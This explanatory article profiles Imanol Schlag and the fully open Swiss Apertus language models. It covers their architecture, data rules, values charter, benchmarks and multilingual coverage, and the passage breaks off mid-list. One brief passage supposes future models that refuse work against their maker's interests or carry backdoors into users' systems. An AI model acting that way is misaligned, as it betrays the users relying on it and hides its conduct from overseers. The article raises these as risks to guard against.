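# Imanol Schlag on sovereign and public-interest AI infrastructure for Switzerland and Europe

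## Imanol Schlag and the Apertus project

Imanol Schlag is a research scientist at the ETH AI Center in Zurich and one of the three leaders of Apertus, a family of large language models (LLMs) that Swiss public institutions develop and publish together with the data and code behind them. An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, translate and answer questions. In his May 2026 talk *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag described AI as critical infrastructure "on par with power and networks" and called for investment in the expertise and machines to build, evaluate and deploy it "on our own terms". He argues for digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or organisation to control the digital systems it depends on, though people disagree about how far that control has to extend. Apertus is the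 main evidence he can offer that public institutions are able to build such systems.

### From fast weights to Apertus

Schlag began with an informatics apprenticeship at a Swiss bank. He then studied computer science at FHNW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, earned a master's degree in artificial intelligence at St Andrews, and in 2023 finished a doctorate under Jürgen Schmidhuber at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano. During his studies he did research internships at Meta, Google and Microsoft. In February 2024 he joined the ETH AI Center, where he also teaches master's students to train large networks on Alps, the publicly funded supercomputer used to train Apertus.

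His doctoral work dealt with networks that rewrite some of their own weights as they read. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run and adapt the model. The best-known result is the DeltaNet, which he published with Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber in 2021. A standard transformer, the design behind most current LLMs, looks back at all the earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) whenever it processes a new one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. The DeltaNet keeps a memory of fixed size instead, a matrix $W$. For each token the network computes a key $k$, a value $v$ and a writing strength $\beta$. It looks up what the memory already holds under that key, which is $Wk$, and writes in only the correction:

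$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \beta\,(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}$$

Each token then takes the same amount of computation however long the text gets. Schlag said in the April 2026 version of the talk that some of the strongest open-weight models now use the DeltaNet.

The technical report on the first version of Apertus, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes a fairly conventional transformer. Schlag made a small contribution to the architecture with xIELU, an activation function he devised with Allen Huang. Activation functions are the simple non-linear steps between a network's matrix multiplications. In trials on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, xIELU and the team's other changes to architecture and training improved efficiency by 30 to 40 percent.

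Schlag leads Apertus with Martin Jaggi, professor of machine learning at EPFL, ETH Zurich's sister university in Lausanne, and Antoine Bosselut, who heads EPFL's natural language processing laboratory. The technical reports list all three as leads without ranking them. At the 2025 launch, the universities introduced Schlag as the technical lead. The three worked with a core team of 17 and several dozen other contributors, so Apertus reflects much more than one researcher's views.

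### How a model is made and run

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The resulting model can continue a text but follows requests unreliably. In post-training, the developers address this by showing the model examples of instructions with good answers, then training it to prefer better answers to worse ones. These steps shape how the model behaves and what it refuses.

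Running a trained model to answer queries, called inference, needs its own hardware and its own operator, who may have had nothing to do with the training. Schlag worries about dependence on others for both training and inference. In his May talk, he argued that whoever serves a model sees every query, while whoever trains it decides its values and refusals. A country could therefore control training but not inference, or the reverse.

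### Three degrees of openness

Schlag sorts AI developers by how much they share. Closed developers keep their models on their own machines and share only the outputs. His examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States and Mistral in France. Open-weight developers let others download the weights. His examples are Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Mistral again, and four Chinese families: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.AI's GLM. Fully open developers "share everything", including training data, code and methods. He puts Apertus in this group, along with Olmo from the American institute AI2, K2 from the university MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, the European projects OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM, and SEA-LION from AI Singapore.

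Google and Mistral appear twice, so the labels fit individual models better than companies. SEA-LION, a Singapore project, is also hard to label. Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, a September 2026 article from the international service of Switzerland's public broadcaster, reports that the project adapted Apertus and several other models for Southeast Asian languages. When a version is built on an open-weight model, whatever that model's makers withheld remains undisclosed.

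The second degree is enough for some purposes. A hospital or ministry that wants to keep its queries on its own premises can run any open-weight model, including a Chinese one, on its own servers. Full openness also lets others find out what a model learned from and repeat or change its training. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that the project chose Apertus for this reason, because researchers need to know exactly which data went in. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on the current version, lists five things that a fully open project has to publish: weights, data, code, recipes and values, with the values set out in a written charter for the model's behaviour.

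### Apertus 1.0 and its data rules

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS released Apertus 1.0 on 2 September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both models trained on 15 trillion tokens. According to Schlag, the larger model trained on 4,096 graphics processors for three months. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that no fully open model had reached that scale before. Each size came as a pretrained base model and a post-trained "Instruct" version.

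Swisscom (2025), a telecommunications company and the project's strategic partner, states that Apertus is released under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use. Besides the weights, the team published its training code, the scripts that rebuild the training data, its evaluation suites, and intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights taken during training. With these materials and the technical report, which Schlag advertises as a 119-page guide to training an LLM from scratch, an outside laboratory with enough computing power could in principle repeat the work.

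Apertus differs most from other models of its size in its data rules. The team trained only on openly available data, most of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It left out sites that blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt, the standard file for giving instructions to web crawlers, and applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 even to pages collected years earlier. By Schlag's figures, this removed 8 percent of the English data and 4 percent of the rest. The team also filtered out personal information and toxic text, and used only suitably licensed data for post-training. To keep the model from reproducing its training data word for word, the team used the "Goldfish" method, which skips a scattered selection of tokens when scoring the model's predictions, so the model is never trained to predict a whole passage. In the team's tests, this suppressed word-for-word recall even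 of texts that appeared 128 times in training.

The claim that these rules satisfy the law is the project's own, and its wording varies with the speaker. Schlag goes furthest, giving Apertus a tick on one of his slides for compliance with Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which sets documentation and copyright duties for makers of general-purpose models. He gives Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Llama and OpenAI's GPT series a cross. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they designed their filtering to yield compliant models. The launch announcement, EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, mentions only "due consideration" for Swiss data protection and copyright law and for the Act's transparency duties. The wording on the project's website has become more careful. In June 2026 its front page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, included the phrase "Built to meet EU AI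 Act requirements". By November the heading "Compliant at Scale" had become "Responsible at Scale" and the reference to the Act was gone. Claims about memorisation vary too, with Schlag writing "no memorisation" on his slides and the technical report describing strong suppression with some documented failures.

Users also bear some of the legal burden. In a thread titled *Apertus* on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a participant quoted a clause of the 1.0 use policy stating that the model may contain or generate personal data and that each user is responsible for handling it. The policy "strongly" advises users to download a new output filter every six months, so that deletion requests sent to the developers take effect in copies already in circulation. This is a sensible measure, since nobody can recall those copies, but it works only where users install the filter.

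### Versions and dates

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | ETH Zurich and EPFL launch the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus |
| 2 September 2025 | Apertus 1.0 (8 and 70 billion parameters) |
| 15 June 2026 | Apertus Mini, also called version 1.1 (0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters) |
| 24 July 2026 | Apertus 1.5 (8 and 70 billion parameters) |
| 2027 | Apertus 2.0, as planned |

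Apertus Mini is a set of small models for phones, laptops and other modest hardware. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) describe how they were made in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, a paper whose authors include Jaggi but not Schlag. The team ran 1.7 trillion tokens of the original training text through Apertus 8B and, for every token, stored the 256 most likely continuations and their probabilities. Through a process called distillation, the small models then learned mainly to match those probabilities, which carry more information than the single token that actually came next. This took less than 12 percent of the computing needed for Apertus 8B. The team then made compressed copies by storing the weights at lower precision, which is known as quantization. The paper lists 24 new checkpoints, while the project's website lists 16 models.

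For version 1.5, the team continued pretraining from the 1.0 weights, with about 4 trillion further tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. Xu and colleagues also converted images and sound into tokens, adding 131,072 image codes and 4,096 audio codes to a text vocabulary of 131,072 entries. The model can now take images and audio as input, though it still answers in text. It can handle 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, and users can switch on a "thinking" mode in which it reasons before it answers. The data rules did not change. The licence is still Apache 2.0, but anyone who downloads the final models must first accept an acceptable-use policy.

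Version 2.0 has been delayed. In April 2026 Schlag's slides ended with 1.5, then in training. In May he added 2.0 for "later this year", with a model up to ten times larger that would cost the same to deploy. He did not explain how, but a reasonable guess is a mixture of experts, the usual method, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Schlag obtained a grant in 2025 for work on "Mixtures of Multilingual Experts". On the day 1.5 was released, Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), a post by the project's official deployer outside Switzerland, still promised version 2 in "months, not years". By early September, Swissinfo reported, the official roadmap gave 2027. On 20 November the project's front page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, still listed 1.5 as the latest release and did not announce 2.0.

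### A foundation model, not a Swiss ChatGPT

The team calls Apertus a foundation model, a general model that others adapt to particular uses. ChatGPT, by contrast, is a finished product that combines a company's models with servers, an interface, search and filters. According to the Swiss launch announcement, Apertus is a "building block" for chatbots, translation systems and teaching tools, and practical use requires further components. Hernández-Cano and colleagues were stricter in their safety advisory, telling developers to deploy Apertus only after extensive adaptation to the intended use and additional testing. *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), compares the model to an engine.

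Much of the public still encountered Apertus as a chatbot. Swissinfo's launch-day article was headlined *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*, although it reported that the team did not want to compete with American budgets. Several websites added a chat interface to Apertus, people asked it everyday questions, and within weeks some were calling it "unusable". Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg who is not listed among the model's developers, blamed these sites for the confusion. In Swissinfo's *Apertus critics “misunderstand” Swiss AI model*, he said that the universities had not built a Swiss ChatGPT and that the chatbots were secondary. That October, a Swissinfo fact check, *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus*, rated the claim that Apertus is Switzerland's ChatGPT as false.

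Still, the critics had some reason to judge Apertus as a chatbot. The team had trained the Instruct versions to answer users and had published a system prompt (standing instructions) for running Apertus as a chatbot. The launch announcement also directed people outside Switzerland to Public AI, whose service includes a chat page that runs a version made for answering questions.

The distinction does help in tracing a fault. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tried Apertus in a search tool for the city's residents and got a wrong figure for Zurich's population. The error was partly due to the retrieval software, which is separate from the model and had failed to pick the most recent source.

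By 2026, outside organisations were building products on Apertus. Current AI, a group that wants a public alternative to proprietary AI, built an experimental chatbot on the model in seven weeks, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. In September, the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant Lumo. Anchisi (2026) notes in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that this gave the researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use.

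In the July announcement by CSCS (2026), Schlag says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". His plan for version 2.0 nevertheless lists "reducing the gap with leading open weight models" as an aim. Organisations that can download Qwen or Llama for free will compare Apertus with them, however the team describes it.

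## An alternative to American and Chinese models

Schlag bases his case for a Swiss model on three claims about critical infrastructure, users' queries and a model's values. In May 2026 he presented them on one slide and concluded that outsourcing AI puts both data and behaviour under foreign control.

Schlag had put it more sharply a month earlier, in the April version of the talk. He called dependence on a handful of foreign providers a "strategic risk", complained of models "aligned to foreign interests", and called it "undemocratic" that a few private companies, mainly in China and the United States, hold so much power. A fully open model from public universities addresses the worries about both foreign dependence and private power, so Schlag has little need to separate them. But a closed model from a Swiss company would address only the worry about foreign dependence.

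In June 2025, ten weeks before the model's first release, Schlag spoke at an event run by the software company Panter. Panter (2025) quotes him as saying that Switzerland was "deliberately setting a counterpoint" to mostly US-influenced models such as ChatGPT and Claude. He objected that such models lean towards English and American culture, and that their makers restrict access and disclose little about data or training.

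In an interview with the Swiss IT company ti&m, Schlag's co-lead Martin Jaggi spoke of organisations that "do not want to rely on providers from the United States or China". Jaggi was describing what some customers want, which is a more modest claim than Schlag's about what a country needs.

### How much a country has to own

Countries run power grids and telephone networks partly on equipment they buy abroad, so treating AI as infrastructure does not settle who has to build it. Christian Laux, a Swiss lawyer, makes a related objection in ti&m's *Digital sovereignty has become a marketing concept*. Fifty years ago, he says, nobody would have asked about sovereignty when buying a car. In his view, "sovereignty" now means anything from "made in Switzerland" to fully open-source software, and even American cloud companies can claim it. He would rather agencies and businesses list and manage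 their dependencies.

According to Laux, state measures might be justified if a critical majority of agencies depend on the same supplier, because its failure could then affect much of the country. A single agency that depends on one supplier may lose its own ability to act, but Switzerland as a whole does not. Schlag's first claim could therefore be assessed by counting the agencies that depend on the same supplier, though Schlag's slides contain no such count. Laux's threshold also allows for cheaper remedies than a national model, since agencies could spread their work over several suppliers, including foreign ones.

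In *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026), an interview in the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche, CSCS director Thomas Schulthess says that a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous. Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, is a good example. It has about 11,000 Nvidia processors, by Schlag's figures, and CSCS maintains it in close collaboration with Nvidia and HPE, both American companies. Late in 2025 the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, asked Schlag what Europe should invest in. In the interview, part of *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, he named data centres with the right accelerators, at present mostly Nvidia's, and mentioned alternatives that included Chinese ones.

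An American export rule could therefore delay the next Apertus, but it could not withdraw the weights already released. "On our own terms" is easier to defend if it means being able to carry on with what one already has than if it means needing nobody. Ibrahim (2025) wrote in *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty* that for many, true AI sovereignty remains out of reach.

### Who sees the queries

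The claim about queries is true of any hosted service, including a Swiss one. It is a good reason to run models on trusted machines, but a much weaker reason to train a model, since any open-weight model can run there too. Jaggi concedes in the ti&m interview that Apertus is the same as open-weight models for accessibility, adaptability and practical use.

The open-model version of ZüriCityGPT, Liip's search tool for Zurich residents, ran on Llama and Mixtral before Apertus. In Groningen, a Dutch project set out to reduce dependence on American and Chinese AI by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen, and people on X mocked it for calling such routine work sovereignty. In *Apertus and the Messy Case for AI Sovereignty*, Hoeijmakers (2026) understands the criticism but does not share the amusement. He asks what exactly Europe should be able to do for itself, and suggests that the messier Dutch approach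 may not be a weakness.

Apertus's advantage over a downloaded Qwen has to come from its full openness, because privacy alone does not justify Apertus. Part of this advantage is legal. According to Panter's report of the 2025 talk, licences partly restrict the use of Llama 4 in Europe, whereas Apertus's Apache 2.0 licence has no such regional limits.

Being able to inspect the model matters more, because someone who suspects that it learned from pirated books or slanted news can check the Apertus data but has to trust what Alibaba and Meta say about theirs. Medical researchers also have an interest in inspection, and in June 2026 EPFL presented MeditronFO, a fully open framework for clinical models that builds partly on Apertus. Outside reviewers broadly confirm that Apertus is open. The European Open Source AI Index lists weights from many stages of version 1.0, along with training code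 and good documentation. The explanation of the training data is weaker, and AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* gives the newer version's public data summary grades of C and C+.

Schlag's reasons for building a model also include teaching the next generation, with the motto "What I cannot create, I do not understand". A ministry that downloads Qwen learns how to operate a model, but not how to choose the data or keep thousands of processors working together for three months. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, the ministry would have nobody who could make a successor. Teaching these skills seems the best argument for a national project, and it holds even if few people ever use the model. However, the model would not need to be Swiss in character, and a joint European project could train the same people.

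### The Swiss AI Charter

Schlag claims that trainers decide a model's values, and his main example is Chinese models. He told Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung that their answers about China are basically positive even where Western opinion is critical, and he suspected that such slants would increase. He warned that a model might one day refuse to help with work that conflicts with the interests of its maker or its maker's government. He also raised the possibility of a backdoor in the source code that would let others into the user's system. He presented both as future risks and gave no cases of either.

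The project's own answer is the Swiss AI Charter, two pages or so of principles that the team wrote to guide the model on controversial questions. Hernández-Cano and colleagues drew on Swiss constitutional values, among them neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. The Charter has eleven articles:

1. Response quality
2. Knowledge and reasoning standards
3. Respectful communication
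4. Preventing harm
5. Resolving value conflicts
6. Professional competence boundaries
7. Collective decision-making
8. Autonomy and personal boundaries
9. Long-term orientation and sustainability
10. Human agency
11. AI identity and limits

Each article has between three and nine clauses. Under Article 10, humans must keep ultimate control, and the model must not seek power or try to preserve itself.

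To find out whether the Swiss agreed, the team recruited 163 residents through an ETH laboratory and Prolific, an online survey platform. About 88 percent, or roughly 140, passed an attention check. Participants read each article and said how far chatbots should follow it. Excluding neutral answers, agreement averaged 97.3 percent. It was lowest, at 92.6 percent, for Article 6, under which the model should educate without giving licensed advice.

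This is better evidence that respondents found the Charter unobjectionable than that it captures shared Swiss values, the conclusion Hernández-Cano and colleagues draw. Few people anywhere would oppose clear answers or the prevention of harm, and the team surveyed no other country and offered no alternative text. When respondents ranked the articles by importance, they put knowledge and reasoning standards far ahead. They ranked collective decision-making and long-term orientation, which sound most like Swiss political tradition, relatively low. Schlag says that the Charter overlaps somewhat with Anthropic's guidelines for its models, though he considers it more neutral and better suited to the current generation of models.

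A charter changes nothing until training applies it. For each controversial prompt, the version 1.0 team had the model write ten answers. A second model, the judge, received the full Charter and rated every answer from 1 to 9, and then compared the five best in pairs. The training step that followed adjusted the model to make this quantity small for each answer $y$:

$$\left(R-\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^2,\qquad Z=\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$$

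$R$ is the share of the ten answers that the judge placed no higher than $y$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of $y$ before and after the adjustment. The number $\beta$ controls how much the adjustment may change the model. The expression reaches zero when the model has become more likely to give answers with $R$ above $\beta\log Z$ and less likely to give the others. After a correction for answer length, the team's $\beta$ averaged about 0.03, which puts $\beta\log Z$ near 0.9. Only answers about as good as the best one or two in ten become more likely, so the adjustment depends heavily on which answers the judge ranks highest.

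Apertus is offered as an alternative to American and Chinese models, so it is awkward that the team used both to grade its responses. For version 1.0, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B graded responses to moral and political questions, and a ready-made scoring model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 graded responses to uncontroversial prompts.

How much harm it did depends on how tightly the Charter constrains the judge. The articles leave little room for judgment on a question about medical advice, but "verified facts" and "respectful communication" leave plenty on a question about Taiwan, a topic on which Schlag says Chinese models are biased. The team checked the judge by having Qwen3-32B make good answers progressively worse and testing whether its scores fell accordingly. This check could not have revealed such a bias, because the same model wrote the worse answers and scored them.

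In spring 2026, with version 1.5 in training, Schlag described the judges as "a diversity of strong open-weight AI models" without naming them. Using several judges should reduce the effect of any one model's slant. But of the seven open-weight families on his list, four are Chinese, two are American and one is French, so a panel of strong models would probably still come mostly from the countries he worries about.

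The project can fairly claim that outsiders know all this. The team published the Charter, the judge's instructions and the scoring method, so a critic could substitute another judge and run the step again, which no customer of a closed model can do. The critic could also apply the Charter to Qwen's weights, but couldn't check what Qwen was pretrained on. The team also planned to let other institutions and communities revise the Charter. By July 2026, its name had changed to the "Apertus Charter" in *Apertus v1.5 8B*, Swiss AI's documentation page for the model.

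### How far behind Apertus is

This assumes that people would accept the model as a substitute. Schlag told Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung that the largest models were ten times the size of Apertus 70B, and questioned whether most users need them. Developers test leading models on doctoral-level biology, but a company building a product wants a model that is "good enough" and then as cheap as possible. Small specialised models with access to databases can often meet that need. But he added that getting an excellent small model probably requires training a large one first and distilling it, which supports his case for training large models as well.

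He also said that open projects usually trail closed ones by about six months, citing DeepSeek R1, which caught up with OpenAI's o1 within a few months. But DeepSeek's models are open-weight rather than fully open. In the ti&m interview, Jaggi puts open-weight models a few months behind the commercial frontier and fully open models a few months behind open-weight ones.

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds on Apertus, told Swissinfo that version 1.0 was around two years behind the best American models at launch, a much longer gap than Schlag estimated. Schlag's own comparison fits Magnolfi's figure better. He calls Apertus comparable with Meta's Llama 3 family, which first appeared in April 2024, almost a year and a half before Apertus, and was behind the best American models even then.

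The comparison with Llama 3 holds in part. Before post-training, Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured Apertus 70B at 67.5 percent on general language understanding, against 67.3 for Llama 3.1 70B. On factual knowledge it scored 58.9 against 66.7. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus did better, beating Llama 3.1 8B on both. After post-training the larger model fell well behind, as the team's averages from September 2025 show:

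| Average score, percent | Apertus 70B | Olmo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 57.8 |
| Coding and mathematics | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 | 68.8 |
| Reasoning and instruction following | 61.8 | 75.1 | 83.8 | 79.4 | 73.3 |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 60.4 |

In coding and mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 70-billion-parameter Apertus by 14 points. The team points out that most competing models, but not yet Apertus, had gone through extra reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on problems with checkable answers.

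Others blame the data rules. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that being truly open means giving up some data, which lowers performance. That can only be part of the explanation, because Olmo 2 is also fully open and beat Apertus in three of the four rows with less than half as many parameters.

Version 1.5 was meant to narrow this gap. According to its July 2026 documentation, its performance is "comparable to other models of similar size". In the October technical report, however, Xu and colleagues write that fully open models in general "still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities". Artificialy finds 1.5 much better at translation, vision and reasoning, but still behind other open-weight models on agentic work, where a model carries out a multi-step task by itself.

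The most informative outside test of Apertus 1.5 comes from ZüriCityGPT, a tool that retrieves passages from Zurich's city website and has a language model write an answer from them. In its first report, Liip (2026) compared Apertus 1.0 70B with GPT-4o mini, a budget model that OpenAI had released in July 2024. On questions that real users had asked both systems, 82 percent of Apertus's answers were acceptable, compared with 81 percent of GPT-4o mini's, but 55 percent were good, compared with 72 percent.

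On 7 August 2026, Liip put 20 questions from the first round to Apertus 1.5 and to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in a family OpenAI released that July. Liip's software scored each answer from 1 to 6, counting anything above 2 as acceptable and anything above 3 as good. It also measured faithfulness, or how closely each answer kept to the retrieved sources.

| Same 20 questions | Apertus 1.0 (first round) | Apertus 1.5 (August 2026) | GPT-4o mini (first round) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) |
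|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4.40 | 4.70 | 4.90 | 5.15 |
| Acceptable | 100% | 85% | 100% | 95% |
| Good | 65% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Liip stresses that Apertus matched Luna on 12 of 20 questions and that the gap in average score shrank from 0.50 to 0.45. With 20 questions, a change of 0.05 is one point on one answer. The number of acceptable answers fell because the new version more often declines to answer when the retrieved text lacks the answer. When asked for the mayor's name, it replied that the documents did not contain it, whereas version 1.0 had named the previous mayor.

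In August 2026, Apertus 1.5 still scored lower than GPT-4o mini, by then two years old, had in the first round. That gap is close to Magnolfi's estimate, even though the comparison is with a budget model. Luna was also a budget model, and OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 generation, so the gap to the best models of late 2026 must be larger than any Liip measured.

The test also put Apertus at a disadvantage. Its system used a different retrieval model, a small one from the Qwen family, which contributed to the wrong population figure. Liip also gave Apertus 16,000 tokens of source text per question and Luna 32,000. Some of the gap therefore comes from the surrounding software, but it's impossible to tell how much from these numbers.

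Liip halved the source text to save money. Apertus 1.5 70B, hosted by the Swiss company Infomaniak, cost about four times as much per token as Luna on Microsoft's cloud. The price difference damages Schlag's argument more than the quality scores do, because he had asked for a model that is good enough and as cheap as possible, and Luna was both cheaper and better. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus would cost less, but Liip would like a model between the two sizes.

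Schlag's remaining reply, from the July announcement, is that Apertus is not meant to compete with private frontier models. That is reasonable for a research project but fits less well with his claim that AI is becoming as vital as electricity, since the more a country depends on AI, the more it loses by falling back on a weaker model. A fallback can still be worth having for work such as sorting letters or summarising forms. These tasks do not get harder each year, so a model that can do them now will still be able to do them as frontier models improve.

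Companies that know Apertus well disagree about whether it has reached that point. Damiano Binaghi, head of deep learning at Artificialy, told Swissinfo that his company uses it because it is a good model, adding, "we're not doing charity". Josef Kruckenberg, who leads generative AI projects at Liip, said his company had not yet used it for any client.

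## Swiss German, Romansh and the other languages

Artificialy values Apertus mainly for its languages. The company told Swissinfo that it often prefers the model for clients' translations, especially between Switzerland's four national languages. Schlag also sees languages as part of the case for a public model. He puts multilinguality first, ahead of compliance and local values, when he lists what Swiss researchers can focus on if they build their own models. He also complains that commercial models lean towards English and American culture. Swissinfo cites estimates that only about 10 percent of the data in current AI models is in languages other than English, compared with 40 percent in Apertus.

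The complaint applies to some languages much more than others. Winkler points out in *Apertus tested*, a review for the German technology site heise, that most large models also handle other widely spoken languages but neglect smaller ones. Someone who writes to a chatbot in German, French or Italian therefore gains little from wider coverage. Romansh has only about 60,000 speakers, too few to interest most companies, and public institutions usually do the sort of work needed to serve them.

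### Tokens and the price of a language

Language affects price as well as quality, because providers charge by the token and some languages take more tokens to express the same thing. The software that splits text into tokens starts with single bytes. It joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of text, and repeats this until it has a full vocabulary. Common English words end up as one token, while words from a language that was rare in the sample stay in fragments. In the worst case each byte is a separate token, so a single Tibetan letter, which is three bytes long, takes three tokens.

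If a letter to the tax office takes 400 tokens in one language and 800 in another, the second version costs twice as much to process and takes up twice as much of the model's context window.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues wanted a tokenizer that treats languages fairly, so they compared those of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo on 55 languages. One of their measures was the Gini coefficient, better known from studies of income inequality. For $n$ languages with token costs $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and average cost $\bar c$, its usual form is

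$$G=\frac{1}{2n^2\bar c}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|c_i-c_j|$$

The inequality measure is zero when every language needs the same number of tokens for the same text, and about 0.17 for the two letters above. Mistral NeMo had the lowest value of the four tokenizers. Gemma 2 split text into about as few tokens but needed a vocabulary twice the size. The team therefore adopted Mistral's tokenizer, changing only 47 special tokens, and version 1.5 still uses the same vocabulary for text. Some inequality remains, however, and the 55 languages are only 3 percent of those in the training data.

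### 1,811 languages, 149 or dozens

Apertus 1.0 was trained on text in 1,811 languages, all of which appear in FineWeb-2, an open collection of web pages. Schlag's slides and the Swiss AI Initiative's front page round this down to more than 1,000. Post-training covered 149 languages. Schlag describes Apertus as "conversational in dozens of languages", which is the most useful figure for anyone who wants to talk to the model. Swiss AI's documentation for version 1.5 gives no number, only "a large variety of languages".

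The largest count of languages is a poor measure of how much the model learned of each one. About 40 percent of the 15 trillion training tokens, or 6 trillion, were not English. Split evenly, those 6 trillion would come to about 3.3 billion tokens per language, roughly the text of 24,000 long books.

The actual split is far from even. The team kept languages in the proportions found on the web, and applied its quality filter only to the 20 largest because the amount of text drops so quickly from one language to the next. To preserve the proportions, it randomly kept only a third of the text in each of the other languages for most of the training and a tenth towards the end, even for languages that had little text to begin with. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give shares only for the top 40 languages, which don't include Romansh or Swiss German, but anyone can calculate their shares from the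 public data.

The 40 percent figure is an average. Judging by the size of the data pools, the non-English share fell from about 41 percent in the first stage of training to about a third in the last, as code and mathematics made up more of the data. In the mixture that Xu and colleagues describe for version 1.5, mainly non-English sources supplied less, about a third of the text at first and about a quarter in the final stage before the long-context training. But the text was probably of higher quality, because the team extended its quality filter from 20 languages to 100.

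The post-training data was just as uneven. Of the 4.18 million examples for version 1.0, 1.27 million came from a set of conversations in only eight languages. Another 884,000 were questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia in many languages, while the African-language instructions totaled 7,339. Some of the 149 languages may therefore be covered only by a few questions about Wikipedia articles.

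Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested version 1.0 in 94 languages and call its base models the strongest open ones on multilingual benchmarks. But after post-training, the 70-billion-parameter model scored lower than Llama and Qwen on cultural knowledge. Schlag also cites Global PIQA, an outside test of physical common sense in more than 100 languages, as evidence that the 8-billion-parameter model "belongs to the best". In such tests the model picks the more sensible of two answers, so it can score well in a language it writes badly.

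Many multilingual tests are translations of English ones, so a model may have seen a test question in another language during training. The team found hundreds of such cases in its post-training data for version 1.0, including an English exercise on fractions that the test contained in Urdu. In one collection it considered for version 1.5, its software flagged 9,114 examples, and a manual check of 100 suggested that about 71 percent were real translations of test questions. The team removed the flagged examples, but developers who check less carefully will get inflated scores.

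Removing post-training data with licences unsuitable under the project's rules also lowered multilingual scores. In a trial with a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model, the average over six multilingual measures fell from 51.1 to 48.9 percent. Scores fell most on mathematics problems solved step by step in the language of the question, from 32.0 to 27.3 percent. Scores for knowledge about Switzerland hardly changed, going from 59.0 to 57.9 percent.

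### Romansh

Romansh has five regional written varieties (Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter and Vallader) and a common written form, Rumantsch Grischun, for use across all the regions. A model that mixes these varieties produces text that no Romansh speaker would write.

For version 1.0, the team assembled 46,923 Romansh examples, which it believes is the largest resource of its kind for training an LLM. They consist of dictionary entries, sentences paired with German, French, Italian or English translations, and exercises in telling Romansh varieties apart. After filtering, they made up about 1.1 percent of the post-training examples.

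The examples teach translation and contain hardly any conversation. This may explain why the larger model translated a short passage about the heise publishing house into Romansh well for Winkler, but replied in English that it did not understand when he asked "Co haveis vus num?" ("What is your name?"). The variety may also have mattered, since the question seems to be in Sursilvan and the translation in Rumantsch Grischun. SwissCommunity's *Apertus Switzerland offers the world a Romansh speaking AI model* presented this same model to Swiss people abroad.

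Winkler got mixed results in other languages. The model's French explanation of a search algorithm was excellent apart from odd spacing around punctuation. It answered in Friulian when he wrote in Friulian, but in Ladin, another relative of Romansh, it repeated whole paragraphs and drifted into what looks like Romansh. Winkler tried only one or two prompts per language and thought different settings might have helped.

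*Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun* (Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues, 2025) provides a more systematic evaluation. Human translators translated an existing benchmark into all six varieties of Romansh, so that researchers can compare it with more than 55 other languages. Existing systems translated out of Romansh fairly well but had trouble translating into it. Xu and colleagues report that Apertus 1.0 was better than comparable models at translating from German into Romansh, but had difficulty keeping to one variety.

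For version 1.5, the team tried to correct this with a method called back-translation:

1. It collected texts written in Romansh and used software to identify the variety of each.
2. A separate translation system turned them into German.
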